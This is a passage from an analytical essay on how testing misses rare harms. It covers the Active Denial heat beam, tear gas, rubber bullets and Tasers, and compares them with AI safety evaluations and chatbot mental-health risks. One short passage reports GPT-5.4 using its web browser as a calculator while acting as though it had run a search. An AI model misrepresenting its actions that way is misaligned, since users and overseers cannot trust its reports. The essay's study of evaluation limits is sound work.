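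Showing that a reaction affects fewer than one person in 100,000 requires testing about 300,000 people and seeing no reactions. That is more than 8,500 exercises the size of Kirtland. Rarer harms need proportionally more tests. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) applies the same formula to software and finds that establishing a failure rate of one in a billion takes about three billion runs without a failure.

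A single reaction in *n* exposures raises the upper bound on the rate from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, so one case of hives in 9,000 exposures is compatible with a rate as high as one in 1,900.

### Many shots at few people

At Kirtland, operators fired 636 shots at 35 volunteers, and five people had symptoms that lasted more than a day. That is a rate of 0.8% per shot and 14% per person. The rate per person is the one that matters to someone about to face the beam several times, but it is very uncertain because there were so few volunteers (the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5% to 30%).

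Whether to count shots or people depends on the cause of the injury. A stray reflection could burn anyone on any shot, so every shot is a new test of that risk. Hives depend largely on who is in the beam. Suppose one person in 100 gets hives every time the beam hits them. If operators fire 600 shots at 600 different people, the chance that they never hit a susceptible person is 0.99⁶⁰⁰, or about 0.2%. If they fire all 600 shots at the same 35 people, the chance is 0.99³⁵, or about 70%.

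Many reactions fall between these extremes, because a susceptible person reacts on some occasions and not on others. Statisticians handle this with an effective sample size:

effective sample size = shots ÷ [1 + (shots per person − 1) × ρ]

Here ρ measures how similar one person's reactions are from shot to shot. At Kirtland, where each volunteer took about 18 shots, the effective sample size is 636 if ρ is 0, about 66 if ρ is 0.5, and 35 if ρ is 1. An allergy that causes a reaction every time has a ρ of 1, so the 601 repeat shots add no information about it.

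Safety rules can lower the rate per shot further. In Cook's study, anyone whose skin stayed red or tender for more than 15 minutes took no more shots that day. This was sensible, but it means people who react contribute fewer exposures to the total than people who tolerate the beam.

The same problem affects the demonstrations of 2005 and 2006. Kenny and colleagues count more than 3,500 exposures but only a little over 200 volunteers. The four cases of blistering amount to about one in 875 exposures, or one in 50 volunteers.

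### Tear gas and pepper spray

Police have used tear gas and pepper spray on far more people than have been exposed to the beam, but this use provides poor evidence on rare reactions because hardly anyone counts the people who breathe the gas.

Fraunfelde (2000) wrote in *Is CS gas dangerous?* that current evidence suggested CS, one of the most common tear gases, was not dangerous, but that questions remained. He noted that there was little data on permanent damage after decades of wide use. That lack of data is reassuring only if researchers had looked for the damage. Nobody can apply the rule of three without a count of exposures and a reliable way of finding injuries.

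*Lethal in Disguise 2*, a report on crowd-control weapons, reviews 41 studies of chemical irritants from 2015 to early 2022. Twenty were cross-sectional studies, which examine a group at one point in time, 18 were case reports and three were surveys. Together they covered 119,113 people with 129,451 injuries. Of the injuries, 56% were passing symptoms, 37% were minor and 4% were severe, meaning that they needed treatment such as surgery or a hospital stay. The studies give no severity for the rest. Nineteen people suffered permanent disabilities and 14 died, nearly all from canisters that struck their heads.

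The 4% is a share of recorded injuries, not a risk per exposure. About 88% of the people came from three papers on large databases, such as the records of toxicology centres. Someone who coughs for ten minutes and goes home will not appear in these records, so the risk of severe injury per exposure is probably lower than 4%. In studies that identified the chemical, 10% of 573 injuries from CS and 12% of 2,925 from pepper spray or its synthetic form were severe. The reviewers included small case reports to find severe injuries, which may have raised these percentages.

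The review gives no rates for allergic reactions or asthma attacks. It does report hypersensitivity reactions to both CS and pepper spray, and warns that the chemicals may be life-threatening for people with respiratory problems. It also describes severe heart and lung injuries in people with no history of illness, including police officers, so screening out people with known asthma would not remove every susceptible person. To calculate the risk of an asthma attack, researchers would need to know how many people with asthma breathed the gas and how many of them had an attack.

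CS also shows why a large ratio between the median lethal and incapacitating doses is a poor guide to the risk for susceptible people. The dose is the concentration in milligrams per cubic metre multiplied by the minutes of breathing. *Lethal in Disguise 2* puts the dose that incapacitates half of people at 4–20 and the dose that kills half at 25,000–100,000, a ratio of at least 1,250. But it also estimates that 140 milligrams per cubic metre can kill within ten minutes. That dose, 1,400, is about an eighteenth of the lowest estimate for killing half. Some of this gap may come from differences between the underlying studies, but a dose far below the median lethal dose can still be dangerous for the most susceptible people.

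### Rare failures in AI models

Developers often test an AI model with a benchmark, a fixed list of prompts, and count the harmful answers. Kaur applies the rule of three to these tests. If a model gives no harmful answers on AdvBench, a benchmark of 520 harmful requests, the upper bound on its rate of harmful answers is 0.57%, or about one in 175 similar prompts.

Kaur thinks a clean test result is quite useful for common harms, since 299 clean answers are enough to rule out a rate of 1%. It is nearly useless for rare harms. A model that fails once in 1,000 prompts is 77% as likely to produce a clean result on 520 prompts as one that fails once in 2,000, so the result hardly helps distinguish them.

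These calculations assume independent trials. Repeatedly giving a model the same task is like repeatedly firing at the same 35 volunteers, and *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) warns readers of developers' published results not to treat repeated attempts at a task as independent.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) show that a model can be "susceptible" to particular wordings. They put 313 harmful requests to several small models. When they took only the most likely answer from Llama-3.1-8B, it was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. Rewording a request had an even larger effect. They estimated that Phi-4 would give a harmful answer to one request about spreading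 xenophobic attitudes about once in a million tries, but to a paraphrase with the same meaning 19% of the time.

Sampling 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of computation, so Angell and colleagues build a version of the model that misbehaves more often. They sample from that version and weight each answer by how much more or less likely the original model was to produce it. This gives estimates similar to those from brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. The method requires access to the model's internal weights and relies on an AI judge that can make mistakes. Angell and colleagues tested it only on single requests, not long conversations.

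Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict failures that have not yet appeared. They estimate the probability, however small, that each test query produces a particular bad output. Then they extrapolate from the ten riskiest queries to estimate that probability for the riskiest query in a much larger set.

An invented example shows how the extrapolation works. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the bad output, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 13.8 and 9.2, so testing ten times as many queries cut the logarithm by a third. If the pattern continues, it will fall to 6.1 for the riskiest query in 10,000, which is a chance of about one in 460. For the riskiest in 100,000, the chance will be about one in 60. A developer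 who tested 1,000 queries once each would almost certainly see no bad output.

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is impressive for a hundredfold extrapolation, but a tenfold error could mean 10,000 injured people when the forecast was 1,000. They never extrapolated by more than a factor of about 1,000, and they assumed that people would ask the same kinds of questions after release as before.

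OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has tried to make its tests resemble real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with an older model, had a new model write the next reply, and used AI graders to count 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, they compared their predictions with what the new model did. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations across several releases.

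Most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. The worst miss for GPT-5.4 was in predicting how often the model would use its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search. The prediction was 1.7 cases per 100,000 and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. On average, the method was no more accurate than assuming the new model would misbehave as often as the old one, though it did better than that assumption where rates had changed substantially.

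Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a failure occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not turn up in a simulation of 1 million. The chance of seeing it at least once is about 10%. They also excluded Temporary Chats and the conversations of users who had not agreed to let OpenAI use their data. People may well choose those settings for their most sensitive conversations, in which case the exclusions resemble the beam researchers' medical screening.

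OpenAI's mental-health tests have the opposite bias. The *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that the tests concentrate on cases that earlier models handled badly, so their error rates do not represent ordinary use. A model that fails 9% of these conversations may fail a much smaller share of real ones.

All these methods count bad outputs rather than injured people, and a simulated conversation involves no real person who could become ill. A grader looking for misbehaviour might see nothing wrong with an ordinary, friendly reply that worsened one user's delusions, just as an engineer checking the beam's power would have had no warning of the hives.

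### Distressed users

To learn about effects on people, a developer has to look at the people using the product. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives these estimates:

| Sign | Share of users in a week | Share of messages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (includes less explicit signs) |
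| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

Here too, the rate per person is several times the rate per message. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.07% was about 560,000 people, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed*. By the same arithmetic, 0.15% was about 1.2 million.

These figures do not show how many people ChatGPT harmed, because they do not separate people who became ill while using it from people who were already ill, and they include no similar group of non-users. Some people have psychosis or suicidal thoughts whether or not they use a chatbot, and a person in distress may open ChatGPT because of the distress.

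Some of the flagged users may not be ill. OpenAI compares its detection system to a test for a rare disease. If a disease affects one person in 10,000 and a test is right 99% of the time, then among a million people the test will correctly flag 99 of the 100 who are ill and wrongly flag about 10,000 who are healthy. OpenAI does not say that its own system is this unreliable, but it accepts some false positives to miss fewer real cases, and it warns that its estimates may change materially.

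None of this shows that ChatGPT is harmless. If it made the condition worse in one of every 70 users who showed signs of psychosis or mania, that would be one user in 100,000, which is easy to miss in a figure of 0.07%.

For a product with a billion users, a rate of one in 100,000 people means 10,000 people. If the rate applied to each conversation instead, and every user had one conversation a day, there would be 10,000 cases every day.

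The rule of three cannot settle whether such a harm exists, because it requires a trial with no events, and any large group of people will include some who develop psychosis. Researchers would have to compare users with similar non-users and look for a small excess. A standard approximation gives the number of people needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it:

people per group ≈ 16 × background rate ÷ (excess rate)²

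With a background rate of 0.07%, detecting an excess of one in 100,000 requires testing about 112 million people per group. That is hundreds of times the 300,000 people needed when the harm has no other cause.

Researchers could shrink the groups by recruiting the people most at risk. Suppose the most vulnerable 1% of users accounted for all the background cases and all the excess. Their background rate would be 7% and their excess one in 1,000, so about a million people per group would be enough. A trial that excluded this 1% for their own safety would find no excess, however many people took part.

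## Misuse, error and people who cannot get away

On 4 April 2007, Air Force security troops at Moody Air Force Base in Georgia were training with the vehicle-mounted Active Denial System and testing it in field scenarios. An operator fired at a volunteer airman with the power too high and the shot too long for the distance. The beam gave him second-degree burns on both legs, covering about 8% of his body.

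He received a dose far above the ones that the trials had shown to be safe. He was not unusually susceptible, as far as anyone knows, and nothing was wrong with the measurements of how skin burns.

### The accident at Moody

According to Kenny and colleagues, operators can fire safely even near the beam's peak, where the airman was standing, if they reduce the power and shorten the shot.

A local medical facility sent him to a better-equipped burn centre in Augusta, which released him after two days. The military gave him 30 days' leave, but he chose to return within two weeks. The burns healed without complications, though some redness remained. Early coverage made the injury sound milder. Air & Space Forces Magazine, citing news reports, wrote that a local hospital had treated and released him.

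The Air Force wing at the base investigated. Specialists repeated the shot against a target board and concluded that the settings would predictably blister a person. They attributed the injury to heat alone, not to any unknown effect of the waves. The investigators found that people had not properly followed the weapon's training and safety plans, and recommended more training, clearer procedures and software changes. Kenny and colleagues thought these improvements adequate for this version of the weapon, but did not say whether the new software would block a dangerous setting.

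LeVine, the official who oversaw the weapon, reports in *The Active Denial System* (2009) that the Pentagon changed its rules for exposing people in July 2005, before the accident. It began to allow exposures for demonstrations, training and assessment without the protocols that govern experiments on people. The troops at Moody were training and evaluating, so they probably worked under this policy.

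An overdose had happened before Moody, in a 1999 laboratory accident that gave someone a second-degree burn 2 cm across that needed medical attention (Altmann, 2008, *Millimetre Waves, Lasers, Acoustics for Non-Lethal Weapons*). This is almost certainly the "laboratory mishap" after which, Cook writes, the researchers added hardware, software and administrative controls. In autumn 2006 the weapon's programme office could still say that no later injury had needed medical attention.

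Kenny and colleagues call the Moody burn "the only injury that required medical treatment". They may have meant the only one in the field, since the remark is a footnote to their summary of the field demonstrations, but as written it is wrong. LeVine counts two burns that needed medical care. The American Civil Liberties Union writes in *Don't Let the Military's Deadly "Pain Ray" Machine Invade the L.A. County* that wrong power settings left five airmen with lasting burns. But Kenny and colleagues, who had a briefing from specialists who supported the investigation, describe one injured airman.

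### Why "predictable" is only half an answer

The review panel agreed that existing research had made the injury predictable, which is good evidence that the researchers understood what the beam does to skin. An unexplained injury would have been much more worrying, because it might have meant that years of tests had missed some effect of the waves.

It is weaker support for the claim that the weapon rarely injures people in use. The researchers knew that those settings would burn someone at that distance, but the operator could still select them. The vehicle carried a laser rangefinder, so the crew could have measured the distance.

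A short calculation shows how much such mistakes can matter:

overall risk = (share of shots within the rules × risk within them) + (share outside the rules × risk outside them)

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one shot in 100,000 causes a serious injury when crews follow the rules, and that crews break the rules on 1% of shots, a tenth of which cause a serious injury. In 100,000 shots, crews would cause about one serious injury while following the rules and 100 while breaking them. More laboratory research on skin would barely change the total, whereas halving the number of mistakes would prevent 50 injuries. One bad accident in thousands of exposures is compatible with a low overall risk, but a trial with careful crews doesn't measure the injuries caused by breaking the rules.

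In September 2008, 17 months after the accident, *AFRL research yields nonlethal Active Denial System* (Hengst, 2008) said that the weapon could be used operationally "while maintaining a significant safety margin". Hengst, who worked at the Air Force Research Laboratory, based this on studies of skin, eyes and the dose that makes people flee. Those studies do not show how often an operator will exceed the safe dose. Air & Space Forces Magazine's short item on the announcement, *Research Shows Non-lethal Weapon Safe*, added that at least one volunteer had suffered second-degree burns.

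An operator could fire the weapon again as soon as a shot ended, and Altmann doubted that everyone would observe the experiments' 15-second pause between shots in real operations. He calculated that because the beam is wider than a person, it could burn up to half of the body's surface. Burns over more than 20% can be life-threatening. He concluded that the weapon would be non-lethal "beyond any doubt" only if a technical limiter kept skin from heating past 55–60 °C.

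A weapon's use can differ from the conditions researchers tested when an operator makes a mistake, when someone uses it to do harm on purpose or on a person who cannot get away, or when the target's reaction causes an injury. A limiter would help with only some of these problems.

### Operator error and the death of Victoria Snelgrove

In October 2004 a crowd gathered outside Fenway Park, Boston's baseball stadium, to celebrate a Red Sox victory. A police officer fired into the crowd using an FN303, an air-powered gun whose pellets contain pepper spray. A pellet hit Victoria Snelgrove, a 21-year-old student, in the eye socket, and she died within hours. The officer's lawyer said the officer had been aiming at someone near her who was throwing bottles.

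The officer was certified to use the gun, but *Report of the Commission Investigating the Death of Victoria Snelgrove* (Stern, Downs and colleagues, 2005) found that he had not sufficiently considered that he was shooting at a moving target in a crowd, where a miss could easily hit a bystander. CBS News reported that the commission also blamed poor planning, poor training and a breakdown of command. The mistakes had begun months earlier. According to Police1, a news site for police officers, the department did little research before buying the guns and then failed to train officers properly. The officers did not seem to realise that the gun could kill.

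The maker's claim that the projectiles would not penetrate skin was also doubtful. Pellets hit two other people in the head that night and broke the skin, which the commission thought inconsistent with that claim, the Sun Journal reported. FN Herstal, the maker, replied that the gun had not seriously injured or killed anyone else in the roughly two years it had been on sale. The New York Sun's *Seattle Suspends Use of Pepper Gun Blamed in Death* adds that a couple of hundred police agencies had bought it. This record is weak evidence of safety without a count of how many people those agencies had shot, and where on the body.

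Distance makes such errors more likely. The operator of the heat beam may be hundreds of metres away, watching a screen. The ACLU's *Directed Energy Devices* argues that this gives the operator little chance to judge conditions on the ground.

An AI that prescribes medicine also has operators, namely the patients and clinicians who give it information. If a patient forgets to mention a blood thinner, the AI may recommend a dangerous combination even though its reasoning was sound. A test that uses complete, accurate medical records will miss this error, just as trials with careful crews missed the settings used at Moody.

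### Deliberate misuse

In April 2003 police in Oakland, California, used less-lethal weapons on a protest against the Iraq war, and 50 people were injured. One of them, Sri Louise Coles, was shot in the jaw. New Hampshire Public Radio's *More Police Training Urged on 'Less-Lethal' Weapons* (2005) describes the crowd as peaceful. If that is right, the injuries resulted from a decision to fire on people who posed no threat, and better aim or settings would not have justified that decision.

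A wide safety margin can make deliberate misuse easier. Altmann worries that torturers could use small versions of the heat beam to cause intense pain without leaving burns as evidence. He recommends strict export controls or an export ban on such devices.

For AI, the most serious fear is that a chatbot might help an untrained person make a biological weapon. Hong and colleagues (2026) studied part of this risk in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with either AI models or only the internet, and compared how many in each group completed a core set of biology tasks. The experiment ran from June to August 2025.

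Four of the 77 people with AI help (5.2%) completed the core set of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant either. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6 times.

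The trial does rule out a very large effect. A standard calculation gives a 95% confidence interval for the difference in completion rates, from about 10 percentage points worse with AI to 7 points better. If mid-2025 models had enabled a third of novices to complete the tasks, the trial would almost certainly have detected it.

The result is much less reassuring in relative terms. So few people succeeded in either group that the figures are compatible with AI making success nearly three times as likely. A rise from 3% to 8% might be tolerable for ordinary mistakes, but tripling the number of people able to make a weapon that could kill thousands would be a disaster, and a trial of 153 people is too small to rule that out. The trial also tested novices, not people with some training, and newer models are considerably more capable.

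### People who cannot get away

The beam's safety depends on people moving out of it, and so does part of the legal case for using it. According to LeVine, military lawyers found that the weapon does not cause unnecessary suffering "when used as intended", because the effect is brief and the target can leave. Cook's study excluded people with limited mobility, so its results do not cover them.

People without disabilities may also be trapped. Altmann points out that people at the front of a crowd may be unable to retreat because others are pushing from behind. They also may not know which way to go, because the beam is invisible and wider than a body. The clearest documented case is the Moscow theatre siege, where the gas itself stopped the hostages from leaving.

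Correctional News' *Less-than-Lethal Active Denial Systems* (2014) told prison managers that the Active Denial beam causes a painful "but harmless" sensation because people pull away by reflex. The volunteers in the trials could move out of the beam, but a prisoner in a locked cell may not be able to, and a prisoner in restraints cannot. The ACLU objected to a plan to install a version of the beam in a Los Angeles County jail.

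Someone who is lonely, suicidal or deluded may be the least likely to leave a chatbot conversation, even though any user can close the window. In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and can weaken in long ones. In its example, ChatGPT might correctly direct someone to a hotline when they first mention suicidal intent, but many messages later give an answer that violates the safeguards.

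Long conversations would be riskier even if the safeguards never weakened, because they give the model more chances to fail. If each reply independently has a one-in-1,000 chance of being harmful, a conversation with ten replies has about a 1% chance of containing a harmful one, and one with 200 replies has an 18% chance. If the risk per reply triples after the first 100, the chance for the 200-reply conversation rises to 33%. A test that uses only short conversations would miss most of this risk.

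OpenAI has since changed the product and its tests. In its October 2025 account of sensitive conversations, it said it had added reminders to take breaks, expanded access to crisis hotlines and begun sending some sensitive conversations to safer models. It also estimated that GPT-5 remained more than 95% reliable in long, difficult conversations.

That is an improvement on an admission that safeguards degrade, because it quantifies the problem. The figure still allows for failures in up to 5% of a deliberately hard set of cases. OpenAI has also replaced GPT-5 with newer models, each of which needs its own test.

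Some people have no choice about using an AI system. If a welfare office or prison makes people go through a chatbot to reach a doctor, anyone the chatbot misunderstands has no safe way to opt out. Results from volunteers who could switch to another service at any time would not apply to people in that position.

### Harm from the reaction

In October 2022 police fired tear gas inside Kanjuruhan stadium in Indonesia after a football match. Spectators rushed for the exits, and 135 people died, many of them crushed or suffocated in the crowd. Under the military's measure of risk, most of these deaths would probably be too indirect to count as harm from the gas.

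The same problem arises with one of the intended uses of the heat beam. LeVine imagines a small boat approaching a Navy ship. The ship's crew aims the beam at the driver, who "immediately stops piloting the boat" and ducks for cover. The weapon has worked as planned, but the boat is still moving fast and nobody is steering it. If a family is on board, a possibility LeVine mentions, they could be thrown into the water or their boat could hit another vessel.

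In the 2006 sea trial, the boats had to stay still for safety while the crews on board acted out an attack. The trial could therefore show that the beam repels people on boats, but not what happens to a moving boat when the person steering it lets go. Researchers could have tested that separately, for instance with a remote-controlled boat and dummies.

A correct answer from an AI can lead a user to do something harmful. A chatbot might accurately list the side effects of an antidepressant, and a frightened user might stop taking the drug overnight. An expert checking the answer for accuracy would find nothing wrong. To detect the harm, researchers would have to find out what users did next.

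### Who should answer for misuse

Makers can reasonably argue that they should answer only for harm caused when their weapons are used as instructed. They do not choose the targets, train every officer or stand beside the operator. In Boston, the police also deserved much of the blame. If makers had to pay for every reckless shot, they might stop making weapons that are still much less deadly than firearms, and police departments would have less reason to train their officers properly.

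But following the instructions does not guarantee safety. In *12 Gauge Bean Bag Ammunition Penetration*, Dahlstrom, Powley and Penk describe a man in Canada who was trying to mutilate himself. Police followed the maker's safety recommendations and fired two bean-bag rounds at him, one of which penetrated his heart and killed him. Even if makers are responsible only for harm that occurs when their instructions are followed, they have to answer for a case like this.

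The argument for holding makers responsible for foreseeable misuse is that they often know the most about what can go wrong and can prevent it most cheaply. They can also expect some operators to have had little training. Long Lead's account of the Snelgrove case notes that the United States has no national standard for training officers in less-lethal weapons. A maker that sells to hundreds of departments can therefore predict that some officers, though not which ones, will fire at heads, from too close or into crowds.

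Courts do not always have to choose between blaming the police and blaming the weapon's maker. The Snelgrove family accepted $5.1 million from the city, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Report Faults Police in Red Sox Fan's Death*. They also sued the maker, FN Herstal, for $10 million over its claim that the pellets did not break the skin. The Sun Journal reported that they settled that suit on secret terms, so no verdict divided the blame between the police and the maker.

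Cambridge Day's *Wins for gunmaker and injured Cambridge officer from a federal court decision* (2025) describes a 2025 case in which a jury faulted both the design of an ordinary pistol and the police officer it injured. The gun went off while he was adjusting it under his belt, where he carried it without a holster. The jury found that the gun's design was defective and had caused his injury, but awarded him nothing because it also found that he had used the gun unreasonably while knowing it was dangerous.

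That verdict settled who should pay, not how dangerous the product is. The officer's carelessness may be a good reason to deny him money, but the pistol is just as dangerous for the next careless owner. A police department choosing a weapon needs to know how many people it will injure in the hands of its own officers, whoever pays afterwards, so a maker's report is incomplete if it counts only injuries from correct use.

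The case for including foreseeable misuse is even stronger for AI. A gunmaker loses control of a gun once it is sold, but the developer of a hosted chatbot can still refuse a request, end a conversation or change the model the next day. Some uses outside the tested conditions are also not misuse. For example, a person who talks to a chatbot for six hours has not broken any instruction, and after August 2025 OpenAI could not call the risk of such long conversations unforeseeable.

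Responsibility for deliberate misuse is harder to assign. Developers can reasonably be expected to stop a novice who openly asks for help with a weapon. It is less clear how responsible they are when a skilled person spends weeks disguising each request, especially if that person could have found the same information elsewhere. That depends on how much the AI added to what the person could have done without it, which Hong and colleagues tried to measure.

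The error at Moody was easier to foresee, and a test for it would have injured nobody. Before any crew aimed the weapon at a person, researchers could have asked ordinary soldiers to fire at target boards at unfamiliar distances, under time pressure, and counted how often the soldiers chose settings that would burn someone. After the airman was hospitalized, the investigators used a target board in much the same way.

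## What happened after release

The researchers who tested the Active Denial System knew how many shots they had fired, and doctors examined the volunteers afterwards. Police officers and soldiers who use a weapon on the public rarely have a shot count or medical examinations to rely on. The people they hit run away, go home, or go to a hospital that never contacts the police, so what is later known about the harm depends on who recorded it.

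### What a field record needs

A field record is the evidence on harm that people collect after release. To calculate a rate of harm, researchers need counts of injuries and uses. They also need to follow people long enough to catch injuries that appear late, and they need a way to decide whether the weapon caused each injury.

Doctors' case reports usually don't include how many times a weapon was used. *Kinetic Projectile Injuries Treated During Civil Protests in Los Angeles* (Pearl, Torbati and Geiderman, 2021) describes 14 people who came to one hospital within 48 hours during the protests after the death of George Floyd. These cases are enough to show that police projectiles can cause significant injuries, but not how often they do, because the doctors had no way of knowing how many rounds the police had fired.

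Case reports can make a weapon look much more dangerous than it is, or much safer. Suppose police hit 100,000 people with a new projectile and seriously injure 100 of them, or one in 1,000. Doctors describe 20 of the serious injuries in medical journals, along with ten minor ones. Someone who reads only the journals will see that two-thirds of the injuries were serious, and may conclude that most people who are hit are seriously injured. The maker, using the same reports, divides the 20 published serious injuries by the 100,000 people hit and announces a rate of one in 5,000, which is a fifth of the true rate.

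The number of uses also depends on how each force defines a use. If an officer points a weapon at someone who then surrenders, some forces record a use and others don't. Counting these incidents lowers the injury rate without making the weapon any safer for the people it hits.

### Rubber and plastic bullets

*Death, injury and disability from kinetic impact projectiles in crowd-control settings* (2017), by Haar, Iacopino and colleagues, reviewed the medical literature on rubber bullets, plastic bullets, bean-bag rounds and similar projectiles. The 26 articles it included, out of 3,228 screened, described 1,984 injured people. Of these people, 53 (3%) died and 300 (15%) were permanently disabled. Of the survivors' injuries, 71% were severe, meaning they needed professional medical care.

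Like the tear gas figures, these percentages describe recorded injuries, not everyone the weapons hit. The Morning Star's news story *Rubber bullets might kill people* reported that 3% of people "hit by the projectiles" died, a much more alarming claim that the review doesn't support.

Some of the 26 articles covered only the worst cases. One series from Israel was limited to lethal injuries, so all 17 people in it had died. In another, all 154 people had permanently lost sight or suffered other lasting damage to an eye. Leaving out these two series lowers the share who died from 3% to 2% and the share with permanent disabilities from 15% to 8%. By contrast, the largest series came from a small community hospital in Gaza. Of the 612 injured people in it, one died and none had a recorded permanent disability.

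Haar and colleagues warn that dramatic cases are more likely to be published and that their figures can't be used to estimate precisely how common deaths and injuries are. They explain that better figures are scarce because manufacturers have no duty to record injuries from their products and most countries don't require police to collect such data.

The review is much better evidence about which hits do lasting damage. Of 310 eye injuries, 261 (84%) caused permanent blindness, while only seven of 738 injuries to the arms and legs (0.9%, which the paper misstates as 0.009%) caused permanent disability. Selective reporting may exaggerate both percentages, but it is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

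The risk also depends on the type of projectile. Bullets containing metal accounted for 237 of the 300 permanent disabilities. Many of these bullets were rubber-coated metal ones used in Israel and the Palestinian territories, so a police force that fires foam rounds can't estimate its own risk from the totals.

*Lethal in Disguise 2* updated the review with literature from 2016 to 2021. The two sets of results look very different:

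| | Haar and colleagues | *Lethal in Disguise 2* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People injured or killed | 1,984 | 2,190 |
| Deaths | 53 (2.7%) | At least 12 (0.5%) |
| Permanent disabilities | 300 (15%) | 945 (43%) |

The weapons and the patients in the studies had changed, so the figures don't show that projectiles had become five times less deadly and three times more disabling. In the newer literature, 82% of the injuries came from metal birdshot, a hunting ammunition that scatters many small pellets, and 65% were eye injuries. *Lethal in Disguise 2* still makes a strong case against birdshot, since a shooter can't reliably keep the pellets away from people's eyes.

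A long series of cases can still leave the injury rate unknown. *Risks and regulation of rubber scattershot in Switzerland* documents 30 eye injuries from police rubber shot between 1980 and May 2023, 11 of which ended in blindness. That is fewer than one recorded injury a year, but attempts to collect the data systematically had failed. The reviewers argue that under-reporting may have helped prolong the weapon's use.

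The newest American figures come from *Misuse of Crowd-Control Weapons in the United States*, a report Physicians for Human Rights published in July 2026. Researchers from the group and the University of California, Berkeley, used videos and photographs to verify 412 incidents in which officers misused crowd-control weapons at immigration protests between June 2025 and May 2026. Of these incidents, 119 involved visible or self-reported injuries, with 203 injuries in all. The weapons included tear gas and pepper balls as well as projectiles.

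The researchers call this an undercount, because a camera can't record hearing loss or lung damage, and they had no police or hospital records. But the share of incidents with injuries, 29%, may overstate how often misuse injures someone, because people are more likely to film and share an incident when someone is bleeding. Journalists made up 43% of the people subjected to misuse, probably in part because they carry cameras. The researchers also left out correct uses of the weapons, so we can't tell from their data how often officers misused the weapons or how many people officers injured while following the rules.

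Los Angeles County accounted for just over 40% of the incidents but at least 169 injuries, CALÓ News reported. Projectiles were the weapon most often misused in Los Angeles and pepper balls in Chicago, which may explain part of the difference. The number of people filming may also explain part of it. Researchers would need records of every use to separate the two explanations.

### Two ways to count Taser injuries

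A Taser fires barbed probes on thin wires and sends pulses of electricity through the body. The pulses make the muscles contract, and the person usually falls. Researchers have studied the Taser's use in the field more thoroughly than that of most other less-lethal weapons, and the results at first seem to conflict.

Bozeman and colleagues (2009), in *Safety and injury profile of conducted electrical weapons*, tracked all 1,201 uses of a Taser or similar weapon on criminal suspects at six US police agencies over three years. They therefore included arrests without injuries as well as those that ended in hospital. After each use, a doctor at the agency reviewed police and medical records and sorted injuries into categories that the researchers had defined in advance.

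Three people (0.25%, 95% confidence interval 0.07% to 0.7%) had significant injuries. Two had bleeding inside the skull after falling, and one had rapid muscle breakdown. Another 492 had mild injuries. Wake Forest University Baptist Medical Center's *Nationwide Taser® Study Finds Serious Injuries Rare after Taser Use* (2009) reports that police or doctors had documented alcohol or intoxication in almost half the cases. Laboratories would normally exclude such people, so this study is better evidence about ordinary arrests than a trial on healthy volunteers could be.

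A review of medical records will miss an injury if the person never sees a doctor. Agencies that agree to have a physician check every use of a weapon may also be more careful than most, so their injury rates may be lower than those elsewhere.

The news agency Reuters started from deaths instead. It identified more than 1,000 that occurred after US police used a Taser, and obtained official rulings on the cause of 712 of them. Reuters' *Factbox*, a later article on communities rethinking their use of Tasers, gives a total of at least 1,081 deaths, including at least 49 in 2018.

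The number of Taser deaths ranges from zero to over a thousand, depending on the rule for deciding what the weapon caused:

| What counts as a Taser death | Deaths |
| --- | --- |
| Any death after police used a Taser | At least 1,081 |
| An official ruling lists the Taser as a cause or contributing factor | 153 of the 712 rulings Reuters obtained |
| A Taser caused a fatal fall or started a fatal fire, according to its maker | 24 |
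| The shock directly killed the person, according to its maker | 0 |

The maker's figures come from an account by the Equal Justice Initiative, a US legal nonprofit, which also noted that no government agency tracked deaths after Taser use. The maker refused to give reporters its data on deaths.

The first rule is too broad. Police often use Tasers on people who have taken drugs, have heart disease or are fighting several officers, and some of them would have died anyway. In many of the deaths Reuters found, officers had also used pepper spray, punches or restraint holds. The last rule is too narrow for anyone deciding whether to buy the weapon, because a death from a fall caused by a Taser matters as much to them as a death from a stopped heart. The rulings are a reasonable middle course, but they depend on the judgement of individual medical examiners, who often listed several causes. They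 also cover only about 70% of the deaths in Reuters' original count.

The conflict with Bozeman's study largely disappears when deaths are counted by the same rule. Two of the 1,201 people in the study died in police custody. The medical examiners did not find that the weapon had caused or contributed to either death, so neither counted as a significant Taser injury. Reuters would have listed both under its broad rule.

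The study was also too small to find rare deaths. If, for illustration, Reuters' 1,081 deaths came from two million uses and the Taser contributed to 21% of them, the same share as in the rulings, it would have contributed to about 230 deaths, or one for every 8,600 uses. A study of 1,201 uses would then have an 87% chance of finding no such deaths. Serious injuries can therefore be uncommon in any one police department while hundreds of people die across the country. By the rule of three, a study of this size that found no deaths from the weapon would still be compatible with a rate as high as one in 400.

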